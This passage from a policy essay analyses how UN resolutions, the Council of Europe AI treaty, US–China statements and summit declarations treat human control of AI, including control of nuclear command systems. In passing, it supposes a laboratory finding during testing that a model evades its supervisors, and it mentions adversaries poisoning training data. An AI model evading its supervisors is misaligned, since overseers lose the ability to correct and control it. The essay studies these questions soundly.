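The phrase about human control is also gone, and nothing in the Chinese resolution concerns control or oversight of AI systems. Its clause on harm repeats the American wording about "improper or malicious" conduct almost exactly, but mentions only "potential risks and challenges" where the American text lists consequences.

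China had asked for human control in October but left it out of its own resolution the following July. Some other delegation may have objected to it, or China may have thought it out of place in a text about training and infrastructure. Either way, the resolution attracted more than 140 co-sponsors without it, which counts slightly against the idea that human control is a uniquely unifying subject. The resolution offered help to developing countries, which make up most of the Assembly, and that was probably a much better reason to sign than a mention of human control would have been.

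### Leaving armies out

Both resolutions exclude military AI. The American text defines "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" as systems "in the non-military domain", while the Chinese text does not "touch" on military development or use.

Only Russia and a handful of other states voted against the Assembly's resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons, but Russia did not ask for a vote on either civilian resolution. Excluding military uses from the civilian resolutions therefore removed only a few objectors. The exclusion probably mattered more to the two sponsors, the United States and China, which could each support the other's draft because neither draft affected the forces they were building against each other.

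The exclusion depends on what someone uses AI for, so the resolutions can cover one use of a model and not another. A system that schedules food deliveries for an aid agency could also schedule ammunition deliveries for an army. Rivalry between armed forces is also one of the likelier reasons people might hand decisions to machines too quickly, and the two resolutions do not address it.

### The Global Digital Compact

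In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact at the UN's Summit of the Future. It covers digital policy generally, and only the last of the five objectives listed in Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* is about AI. An earlier draft, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Rev.1*, included a promise to "strengthen" international governance of emerging technologies, which became a promise to "enhance" international governance of AI in the adopted text.

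China's Initiative had supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. The Compact led instead to a scientific panel and a global dialogue, neither of which can give orders to governments. The Compact also promises to promote "robust human oversight", where the Initiative referred to "human control". An auditor who reads a system's logs at the end of each week is overseeing it, but control requires the ability to stop it while it runs. Governments that agree to oversight have therefore not clearly agreed to keep that ability.

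### What the treaty requires

In 2019 the Council of Europe asked a committee to study whether an AI treaty was feasible. A second committee took over in 2022 and drafted and negotiated the text, which the organisation's ministers adopted on 17 May 2024 as the Framework Convention on AI. A framework convention sets general duties. Each state carries them out through its own laws, and later agreements can make them more specific.

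The duties in the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) concern "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems", from design to retirement. This wording makes human activity the subject of regulation, and the Council of Europe says in its summary that the treaty "does not regulate technology".

Suppose a welfare office uses AI to decide who receives housing benefit. The state must have measures to assess and reduce the risks to human rights, and to monitor them while the system is in use. Where appropriate, it must require testing before the system is first used. Claimants must be able to get enough information to contest a decision and to complain to an authority. If they are dealing with a chatbot, the state must try to ensure that they are told. The same duties apply if a company runs the system on the office's behalf.

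The duties are looser when a bank uses similar software to approve loans. Each state must "address" the risks from private companies, but it can choose between applying the treaty's principles to them directly and taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. The other measures may be administrative or voluntary, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Norway declared that it would apply the principles directly. The EU will apply them through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.

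States must also consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. The treaty bans nothing itself.

Some activities fall outside it:

- **National security.** A state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, whoever carries them out. Those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Ordinary police work stays inside the treaty unless national security is at stake.
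- **National defence.** This is excluded completely. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which kept defence out of the organisation's work long before anyone was negotiating about AI.
- **Research and development.** Systems not yet available for use are exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The last exemption matters most for loss of control, because a laboratory may first discover during testing that a model evades its supervisors. The treaty's main duties do not apply if the test could harm nobody outside the laboratory. But the parties agreed to exchange information, as appropriate, about risks that arise "in research contexts". A government could use that clause to warn others about a model that behaved dangerously in a laboratory, if it thought the behaviour threatened human rights or democracy.

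By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The signatories include Britain, Switzerland, Ukraine, Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay and the United States, which signed on the opening day. Only the EU had ratified it, at a ministerial meeting in Moldova that May (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty was still not in force, more than two years after governments first signed it. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*), and the EU's does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member.

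### From "human-defined" to "implicit" objectives

The treaty's definition of AI is closer to the agent framing than its duties are. The definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which changed it during the treaty negotiations.

In 2019 the OECD described an AI system as a machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". On 8 November 2023, a week after Bletchley, it replaced this phrase with "for explicit or implicit objectives". It also added "content" to the list of outputs, which brought in chatbots and image generators, and said that systems differ in how far they adapt after deployment. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* highlighted the omission of human-defined objectives.

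An email filter has an explicit objective, because its developer tells it to separate spam from everything else and counts its mistakes. A chatbot's objective is harder to write down, because its developers train it to predict text and then reward the answers that people prefer. The objective it ends up with may not match any instruction they gave. Read literally, the 2019 definition did not count a system as AI if no person had defined its objective, and a company might have used that to argue that a law did not cover its product.

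The Convention copies the OECD's 2023 definition almost word for word, and the EU's AI Act has a close variant. The US Congress had already put the 2019 version into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, so laws on the two sides of the Atlantic describe AI differently. The Council of Europe's drafters said they wanted to match the terminology used elsewhere, and they also meant to exclude simpler software that only follows rules written by people. A basic thermostat, which counts as an agent in Russell and Norvig's textbook, is not an AI system under the treaty.

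Governments accepted this more agent-like description with little of the disagreement that definitions caused in the autonomous weapons talks. In those talks, the wording of a definition affected which weapons a rule might restrict, and armies had weapons they wanted to keep. The OECD's definition restricts nothing until a legislature attaches duties to it.

The treaty's drafters attached all the duties to people. In their explanatory report, they warned against treating AI as human in ways that interfere with human dignity, much as the autonomous weapons group had done in 2019. They also wanted actions and decisions to be traceable "back to specific individuals or entities". Margaryan's complaint that the word "agent" hides the people in charge does not apply to a text like this, because a system's owner has to answer for what it does even if it has objectives that nobody wrote.

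### Did a duty on people make the treaty possible?

Regulating human conduct helped the negotiators because states already had duties to protect human rights, which the drafters could apply to a new technology. According to its explanatory report, the treaty is not meant to create new human rights obligations. A treaty that required states to keep AI under control would have needed an agreed definition of control, which governments still do not have.

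The autonomous weapons talks show that this was not enough by itself. The proposals there also regulated human conduct and started from existing law, but Russia still refused to "negotiate". Neither Russia, which the Council of Europe had expelled in 2022, nor China took part in the treaty talks. The non-European participants, including the United States, Japan and Mexico, were states "sharing the values and aims" of the organisation, according to the explanatory report. Governments that might have blocked a text were mostly absent, and the treaty left out defence and national security, the subjects most likely to make the others block it.

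The way Norway treats its benefit claimants also gives neither Norway nor Britain an advantage over the other, so the prisoner's dilemma that makes limits on AI development hard to agree does not arise for a welfare office. A milder form of it does arise for companies that compete across borders, and for them the negotiators let each state choose its own measures.

Breaches are also easier to detect. People whom an AI system has treated unfairly usually live in the state that made the promise and have a reason to complain, whereas a promise about a dangerous model that nobody has released has no such complainants. States must also report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, so governments do not have to inspect each other's laboratories.

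| Text | Source of harm | What it restricts | Who owes the duty | Who refused | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Initiative, 2023 | Misuse, interference by states and unequal access | Use and, in a phrase, loss of human control | Mostly states; laboratories for control | No one had to accept it | No means of checking |
| Resolution 78/265, 2024 | Improper or malicious conduct | Use that cannot comply with human rights law | States, as a recommendation | Nobody asked for a vote | No means of checking |
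| Resolution 78/311, 2024 | The same conduct, and being left behind | Nothing | States and international bodies, as a recommendation | Nobody asked for a vote | No means of checking |
| Framework Convention, 2024 | Activities that threaten rights, democracy or the rule of law | Use, and some design and testing | States, for public bodies and, more loosely, companies | Russia and China were not in the talks | Complaints by individuals and reports by states |

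There are too few AI treaties to fully separate these explanations. A binding treaty on loss of control among the same friendly governments would be a useful comparison, but nobody has tried to negotiate one. The evidence so far suggests that placing the duty on people made the treaty easier to draft, while its membership and exemptions determined whether there would be one.

### Whether the consensus was empty

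A critic can say that none of this depended on a helpful description of AI, because governments will agree to almost anything that requires nothing of them. Both UN resolutions are recommendations full of "encourages" and "where appropriate". The Compact's wording became "increasingly vague" as negotiators looked for consensus, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact*, and critics said it was too weakly grounded in human rights law. The treaty's drafters say they kept its principles general on purpose. The treaty allows states to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a state could meet many of its duties by keeping its existing laws.

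The disputes around the Global Digital Compact are weaker evidence than they seem that its text has substance. Observers feared until very late that the Compact would fail. On the day of adoption, Russia proposed an amendment against interference in states' domestic affairs to the Pact for the Future, the larger agreement to which the Compact is attached, and the General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it. But Russia's objection was about sovereignty and had no special connection to AI. Diplomats also fight over vague wording because they expect someone to quote it in the next negotiation.

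The legal analysis *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* argues that the treaty's duties take their content from the human rights law with which states must comply. The treaty's principles can in turn guide how human rights standards develop. For example, a vague duty of transparency could become more demanding if a court used it to decide what a benefit claimant was entitled to know. This can happen only in states that have joined the treaty. In the EU, the treaty adds little to the rules for companies, which the AI Act already regulates.

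The critic's argument is strong on the resolutions, but it does not explain why they leave out loss of control. A weak sentence about it would also have been easy to accept, as Bletchley showed, and India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia accepted a blunt one in Seoul between the two resolutions. The most likely explanation is the subject of the texts. The sponsors wanted the support of countries that were worried about getting too little AI, and a warning about machines escaping human control would not have helped win it.

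## Human control of nuclear weapons, 2022 to 2025

The 2024 UN resolutions on civilian AI did not cover military uses, but since 2022 governments have repeated one military promise in a series of texts, that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. For most of that time, the texts described AI in much the same way, while the partners, the forum and the scope of the promise changed a great deal. This makes the promise the closest thing to a controlled comparison in this subject. If the description of AI decided what governments could accept, China should have given similar answers in September and November 2024, but its answers differed.

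### The wording of 2022

In July 2022 France, Britain and the United States submitted a paper to a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises only those three, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, in a sentence that did not mention AI. They repeated the promise in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a joint statement to the UN, and called it long-standing.

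The word "informing" extends the promise to what happens before a leader decides. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Petrov had no authority to launch, but his judgment was critical to what Soviet leaders would hear. Under the 2022 wording, a government should keep a person in a role like his. "Executing" covers the steps after the decision, when officers authenticate the order and crews carry it out.

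Each government still decides which actions are "critical" under the promise, and "involvement" could mean anything from checking the raw data to pressing a button when a screen turns red.

### Out of one text and into another

The United States included the same sentence on human control of nuclear weapons in the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, worded as something that states "should" do. By November it had removed the sentence. Washington may have done so because most of the governments it hoped to recruit had no nuclear weapons, or because a nuclear clause could have drawn the declaration into old disputes about disarmament, but both explanations are guesses. China and Russia did not join even after the sentence was removed.

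The sentence on human control of nuclear weapons appeared again in the Blueprint for Action from the REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024, with an added clause protecting the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. China refused to sign the Blueprint, but this does not prove that it objected to the sentence, because the Blueprint dealt with military AI in general and came from a process that American allies had organised. Two months later, China accepted a shorter version of the sentence in a meeting with the United States alone.

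### The Lima readouts

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They did not sign a joint text, and each government published its own account. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) and, about three and a half hours later, its spokesperson's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

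| Subject | White House readout | First Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Both leaders "affirmed the need" for human control over the decision to use them | Both leaders "stressed the need" for it | Both leaders "affirmed the need" for it |
| Risks and safety of AI | Both want to address the risks and improve safety | No such sentence | Both want to deal with the risks and make AI safer |
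| Military AI | Both want to develop it prudently and responsibly | No such sentence | Both want a "prudent and responsible attitude" |
| Benefits of AI | Both want cooperation and "AI for good for all" | The same | The same |
| Cyberattacks | Biden raised Chinese attacks on civilian infrastructure | Xi said there was no evidence of them | The same |

All three accounts give the nuclear promise in the same words: to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This makes them better evidence of agreement than a single readout would be. The spokesperson's overview shows that China also accepted the American account of what Xi said about AI risks and military AI, though it did not publish those points in its first readout.

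The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted earlier reports that the United States had been pushing a reluctant China towards the nuclear agreement. It suggested that this reluctance might explain why the sentence on the agreement came last in the main body of the Chinese readout. The reports may well be right, but the sentence's position is weak evidence for them. The White House put its points about AI in the same order, then added a sentence on military AI. China's first readout lacks that addition, so the nuclear sentence comes last.

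Cyberattacks are a useful comparison because Biden and Xi discussed them in the same meeting. According to the readouts, Biden accused China of harmful conduct and Xi denied it. Affirming human control of nuclear weapons involved no accusation. This fits the expectation that rivals find it harder to agree about each other's misuse of technology than about a danger they share. But the two subjects also differ in what governments would have to give up. A government that stopped hacking its rival would lose intelligence and perhaps a weapon, whereas neither leader at Lima apparently wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war.

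### The year behind one sentence

Biden and Xi had agreed at their previous summit, in Woodside, California, in November 2023, that their governments would work together on AI risk. Their officials met formally on AI in Geneva the following May. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, briefed reporters after the Lima meeting, and the White House transcript of the briefing shows how little the two sides had settled in a year of contact.

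Sullivan said it was the first time the two countries had made the statement. One reporter recalled that China had recently refused to sign the Seoul Blueprint, described it as a deal for "no AI use in nuclear launches", and asked whether Beijing had changed its position. That description overstated the Blueprint, which asked for human control but did not ban AI. Sullivan declined to speak for China. Pressed again, he said only that the two sides had not had the agreement at Woodside but had it now, and that reporters could "fill in the gaps".

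Another reporter asked how imminent the threat was. Sullivan replied that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. Sullivan was concerned about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and described the sentence as a basic principle the two governments could build on. Sullivan would not predict further steps, and when asked whether the incoming Trump administration had promised to carry out the agreement, answered, "No, obviously not."

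The talks took a year to produce a sentence that both governments could accept without changing anything they did. The Americans wanted a start on nuclear risk reduction, which Sullivan defined as practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation rather than limits on the number of weapons. China got a statement between equals, made outside the allied process that had produced the Seoul text, and it committed China to less than that text did.

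### What a decision leaves out

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the systems a state uses to warn, order and direct its nuclear forces. In an analysis for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani list its main functions as situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and carrying out commands. The Lima sentence covers one of these functions, decision-making.

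Suppose one AI system uses satellite and radar data to report incoming missiles, a second ranks the possible responses, and a third is ready to send the order to the crews. The president has ten minutes and picks the option at the top of the list. A person has decided to use nuclear weapons, so the government has kept the Lima promise. It is less clear whether it has kept the 2022 promise, which depends on whether anyone was involved in checking the warning and whether the government considers that step critical.

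An example with invented numbers shows why the earlier steps matter. Suppose one suspicious sensor reading in a million comes from a real attack, and the warning system catches 99 percent of real attacks but raises a false alarm for one harmless reading in 100,000. In 100 million readings, the system would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm would mean a real attack only about 9 percent of the time. A president who heard that the system was "99 percent accurate" could have complete control of the decision and still start a war by mistake.

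The same arithmetic supports using AI. If a better system cut false alarms tenfold, about half of all alarms would be real, and the president would make a much better-informed choice. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, argues more generally that AI could improve early warning, reduce false alarms and so prevent accidental launches.

It is hard to tell whether a system that seems better actually is. Mennesson and Harjani point out that there is little data for training AI on nuclear crises, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in a real one. An enemy could also corrupt the training data so that the system ignored a particular kind of threat, and people might not notice until a crisis. People under pressure may also trust a machine's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion.

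The United States, China and Russia, the three largest nuclear powers, are all interested in using AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Observer Research Foundation reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, based on American, Chinese and Russian sources. The goals for early warning are better assessment of attacks in the American sources, better strategic warning in the Chinese ones, and faster detection and prediction of damage in the Russian ones. Sources from all three countries discuss using AI to help commanders decide and to support targeting, and some Russian sources mention using it to plan retaliation. The comparison is evidence of interest and does not show what any of the three has deployed. Chinese strategists have also warned against relying on AI too much.

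The Lima sentence allows all these uses. It also does not specify which human must be in control. Because it does not mention AI, it would rule out a launch system that ran on simple fixed rules as well as one that ran on a neural network.

### Resolution 80/23

In October 2025 Mexico asked the General Assembly to cover the whole system. The UN General Assembly catalogue lists Mexico's co-sponsors as Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, none of which has nuclear weapons. The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Klare, who describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with these risks.

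The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), does three main things:

- The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons.
- It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies and doctrines that put this principle into practice and affirm that AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons.
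- It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on the agenda for the following year.

The resolution is a recommendation, even though it uses the word "demands". Under its call to publish, states need only inform other governments about how they carry out their policies, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security. "Nuclear-weapon states" is the NPT's term for the five it recognises, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could argue that the request is not addressed to them.

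The resolution describes AI in several ways at once. Governments worried that AI systems might malfunction or "hallucinate", which is a failure of the system; that enemies might exploit or break into them, which is a deliberate attack by people; and that faster machines would leave people less time to act, which is a consequence of delegation. The resolution's demand is about delegation, and would apply whichever of the three worried a government most.

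The Assembly also quoted and took note of what China and the United States had affirmed at Lima, and it urged "other similar explicit declarations". It quoted the 2022 wording too, but attributed it only to France and Britain.

| Text | What people must control | Who accepted it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-power paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision | France, Britain and the United States | Nobody else had to take a position |
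| First version of the Political Declaration, February 2023 | The same | The United States, which drafted it | The sentence was gone by November |
| REAIM Blueprint, September 2024 | The same | More than 60 countries | China |
| Lima readouts, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China | Nobody else had to take a position |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | NC3 systems as a whole | 118 countries | 9 against and 44 abstaining, including every nuclear-armed state |

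The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the nine states that voted against it were the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

### The reasons governments gave

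Russia gave the fullest explanation, which appears in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). It objected to discussing AI in nuclear systems separately from the rest of the strategic balance, and wanted the discussion held mainly among nuclear-armed states. It also called the draft premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. Russia argued that without shared definitions, states could interpret any commitment very differently.

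That last argument is reasonable. Switzerland voted for the resolution but similarly complained that the text did not address what human control requires in the special case of nuclear weapons. Russia's conclusion does not follow so easily, though. The resolution calls for the common understandings that Russia said were missing, and governments could wait a long time for definitions if they don't start discussing them first.

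The French delegation spoke for the United States, Britain and France. Their only stated objection to the draft was that it did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They voted against a resolution on human control while repeating their 2022 promise of human control, which goes further than the one made at Lima.

India abstained, saying that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, that AI could improve NC3 and that "a technology as a whole should not be stigmatized" (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Japan also abstained and, like India, wanted more balance between risks and opportunities. According to Mennesson and Harjani, Pakistan thought the resolution missed dangers beyond NC3 and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states manage these systems and what they disclose about them.

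Mennesson and Harjani write that China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers, but do not specify which reasons it shared. China's other statements that month suggest that one was its opposition to a uniform standard of transparency. Explaining its vote on a different resolution, Japan's annual text on nuclear disarmament, China said that countries differ in the size of their forces and the threats they face, and that each should adopt transparency measures voluntarily. A request to publish nuclear doctrine on AI is close to the kind of standard China opposed.

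China is less likely to have objected to calling military AI dangerous. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) told the same committee that military AI carried potential risks for strategic security and that regulating it would help build trust and prevent an arms race.

### Five possible causes

Other votes from the same session help distinguish between the explanations. The General Assembly counts below come from the United Nations and from *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

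| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Japan's text on a world without nuclear weapons | 147 | 5 | 26 |
| Humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons | 135 | 11 | 33 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 |
| Reducing nuclear danger | 117 | 50 | 11 |

Russia's preference for talks among nuclear states explains its vote on resolution 80/23 and fits its wish to keep autonomous weapons in a body where it has a veto. Objections to the forum explain the other states' votes less well. France, Britain and China neither opposed nor abstained on the general military AI resolution, which went through the same committee and Assembly. The United States did oppose that resolution because it feared global control over AI, so the forum may also have been part of its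 objection to 80/23.

**Disarmament language.** The Assembly reaffirmed that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, and applied its demand to the period until then. Nuclear powers often dislike such language. But France, Britain and the United States did not mention it in connection with this draft, although in the same statement they objected at length to disarmament language in other drafts, including references to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Nor did any of them vote against Japan's text, whose declared aim is a world without nuclear weapons. Disarmament language may have cost the draft some votes, but on this evidence it did not decide theirs.

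The table still suggests that nuclear politics mattered more than AI. The resolution on AI in nuclear command received 49 fewer votes in favor than the one on military AI in general. It had about as many supporters as the resolutions on banning nuclear weapons and reducing nuclear danger, which have nothing to do with AI, though the totals alone do not show that the supporters were the same countries. Only 9 countries voted against it, compared with 45 and 50 against the two nuclear weapons resolutions, so many governments that oppose those resolutions were content to abstain on this one.

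China is the best evidence that the scope of a promise matters, since it accepted a promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons but did not support one about the whole system. The difference between the two promises is smaller for the three Western powers, because their own promise already covers critical steps before and after the decision, though they can define which steps are critical. The Assembly's wording would also require human control and oversight of AI that routes messages between bases.

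Transparency probably mattered to China and, judging by its reported explanation, to Pakistan. It should have troubled France, Britain and the United States less, because the request to publish a policy applies only to nuclear-weapon states "that have not yet done so", and all three could claim they had.

Several governments said that the resolution made AI sound too dangerous, but something else must have decided their votes, because they split between yes, no and abstention. Australia said that AI was neither good nor bad in itself and that the draft needed more balance, and it voted yes. Switzerland wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and thought one paragraph overstated the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause a nuclear incident. It abstained on that paragraph and supported the resolution. Of the others with this complaint, Japan and India abstained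 on the whole text, and the United States, Britain and France voted no.

Changing the description did not help much either. Mexico revised the draft during consultations that began in July, and the final version includes a paragraph on how AI could help to verify nuclear disarmament. Egypt complained that the sponsors had given up much of the draft's ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported it. Mennesson and Harjani read the nuclear powers' objection as concerning AI's benefits for NC3 systems, which that paragraph does not cover. A government that wants those benefits has a reason to avoid rules on NC3, however favorably the rules describe AI.

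The evidence therefore suggests that the Western powers objected to scope, as part of a wider wish to keep the Assembly out of their nuclear arrangements, and that China objected to both scope and transparency. Russia's stated objection to the forum is credible because it matches Russia's conduct elsewhere. The disagreement about AI itself was over how useful or dangerous it is. None of the opponents quoted here objected to treating AI as something that might make its own decisions, and the United States, Britain, France and India all assumed in their statements that a machine should not decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

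### Whether the promise costs anything

The obvious criticism of the Lima sentence is that both governments promised not to do something neither wanted to do. Sullivan more or less conceded this when he said the risk was not imminent. If a promise requires no sacrifice, keeping it doesn't show whether the same governments could agree on limits that do require one, such as a cap on training powerful models. Leaders are much less tempted to cheat on this promise than in a race to build AI, because giving AI the launch decision would take away their power over the most important choice they could ever face.

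However, a state that fears an enemy will kill its leaders in a first strike may want to be able to retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built a system for this in the 1980s, known as Perimeter, which by most accounts still left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. Faster missiles and faster AI could make such systems more attractive. Promises to keep humans in control are easiest to make before anyone wants to break them, and a government that made one in 2024 would have to break it to automate the decision in 2034.

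The promise has also lasted longer than its critics might have expected. Sullivan had no assurance that the next administration would honour it, but less than a year later Trump's diplomats joined Britain and France in repeating the broader promise of 2022, even while refusing other rules on military AI in the same committee. Six nuclear-armed states voted against a non-binding resolution, and Mennesson and Harjani think they wanted to prevent even such a text from creating expectations about their conduct. The narrow promise may constrain states very little, but the nuclear powers evidently did not think the same of the broad one.

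Verification is the more serious problem. Inspectors cannot see from outside whether an officer would question a computer's warning. States keep their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems secret so that an enemy cannot disable them, and the checks needed to prove human control might also show an enemy where to attack. The Observer Research Foundation notes that states without nuclear weapons see this secrecy as a danger in itself, because rivals can become more fearful when they are unsure how far the other has automated its systems.

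Published doctrine, which the Assembly asked for, would help a little. Other governments could compare it with a state's exercises and purchases and ask about any mismatch. Officers could also explain in general terms how many people must confirm a warning or an order. The United States set a precedent for this kind of limited disclosure when it shared permissive action links in the 1960s. None of this would expose a government determined to lie. Its rivals might learn the truth only during a crisis, with only minutes to judge whether a person or a program would respond.

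## The Paris and New Delhi summits and the UN scientific panel, 2025 and 2026

While the nuclear powers were repeating their promise of human control, the governments that had written about control at Bletchley and Seoul dropped it from their summit texts. The Paris text of February 2025 used the word "risks" once, about the reliability of public information. The New Delhi text a year later did not use the word, and more than three times as many countries signed it as had signed at Bletchley. Loss of control was instead taken up by a UN panel of experts, which wrote in July 2026 that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. Governments had already agreed that the panel would not make policy recommendations.

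### What governments wrote in Paris

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris. Three days before it opened, EU governments received a near-final text, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Its six priorities include closing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and making AI sustainable. Participants launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and called for a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs.

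The Paris statement covers safety near the end, in a three-sentence paragraph on "Trust and Safety". Governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments, and said they would keep addressing the risks to "information integrity". At internet companies, "trust and safety" usually means dealing with fraud, abuse and false content, which are harms that people cause with a tool. The paragraph does not cover systems that evade oversight or include any of the proposals on risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready by then.

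The governments had not simply overlooked loss of control, since the first full International AI Safety Report, which discusses it, came out less than two weeks before the summit. The draft of 7 February already left it out, and the final text differs from that draft in only one sentence, about governance. The subject had therefore been dropped before the leaders arrived, and the refusals on the last day did not cause the omission.

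### Two refusals for opposite reasons

About 60 countries signed, including France, India, China, Japan and Canada. The United States and Britain did not.

JD Vance, the US vice president, told the Paris summit that he had come to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". He also warned other governments against partnering with authoritarian regimes. A British government spokesperson said that London agreed with much of the summit's statement but found too little "practical clarity" on global governance and too little on the "harder questions" of national security.

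The United States was worried about too much governance, and the United Kingdom said it wanted more substance. The Paris statement did not describe AI as something that might escape control, so neither government was objecting to that description.

Britain's reason for not signing in Paris is hard to assess. Three days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits the view that Paris had neglected attackers. But its spokesperson had to deny that Britain was following the Americans, and the two countries have taken the same side on every general AI summit text. Britain did, however, sign the military AI text in A Coruña in February 2026, which the United States refused to sign.

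### New Delhi

The declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

The list is so broad partly because the endorsers promised almost nothing. They "take note" six times and use the word "voluntary" ten times in a short text. They noted, among other things, a charter on wider access to AI, a collection of successful AI projects for others to copy, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook for retraining workers. The words "risk", "safety", "misuse", "control" and "governance" do not appear. The closest the governments came to these subjects was to agree that it "remains important" to deepen their understanding of "the potential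 security aspects", for which they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

At the same summit António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that the new UN panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", SpaceDaily reported. Anyone drafting a declaration there could have used the phrase.

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment. The declaration, expected on Friday, appeared late on Saturday with 88 endorsers. The extra day changed the wording little, since the final text is nearly identical to a draft that EU governments received nine days before the summit's main meeting (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026).

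| | Paris statement, February 2025 | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | About 60 countries | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
| Source of harm | Unequal access, concentrated markets, energy use and false information | Unequal access and "potential security aspects" |
| What it restricts | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who owes the duty | The founders of the new projects, voluntarily | Nobody in particular |
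| Who refused | The United States and Britain | No leading AI power |
| How a breach would show | The projects would not appear | Hardly anything is specific enough to break |

### More signatures, less content

The number of countries signing rose from 28 at Bletchley to 90 at New Delhi, while the declarations went from warning of "catastrophic harm" to not mentioning danger at all. Britain invited few countries and India invited many, so removing the warnings can't explain the whole increase in signatures.

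Under Biden, the United States endorsed the control language at Bletchley and Seoul. Under Trump, it refused to sign the Paris declaration and then signed the New Delhi one, neither of which contained that language. The Paris and New Delhi texts describe AI in much the same way, as a resource that countries should share, but they differ on governance. In Paris, governments reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel, and wanted a "global reflection" that included human rights, gender equality and intellectual property. In New Delhi, they wrote of "respecting national sovereignty" and did not mention the UN.

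That is fairly good evidence that Washington based its decisions on the forum and the obligations involved rather than on how a text described AI. It also stayed out of the more practical A Coruña text in the same month as the New Delhi summit.

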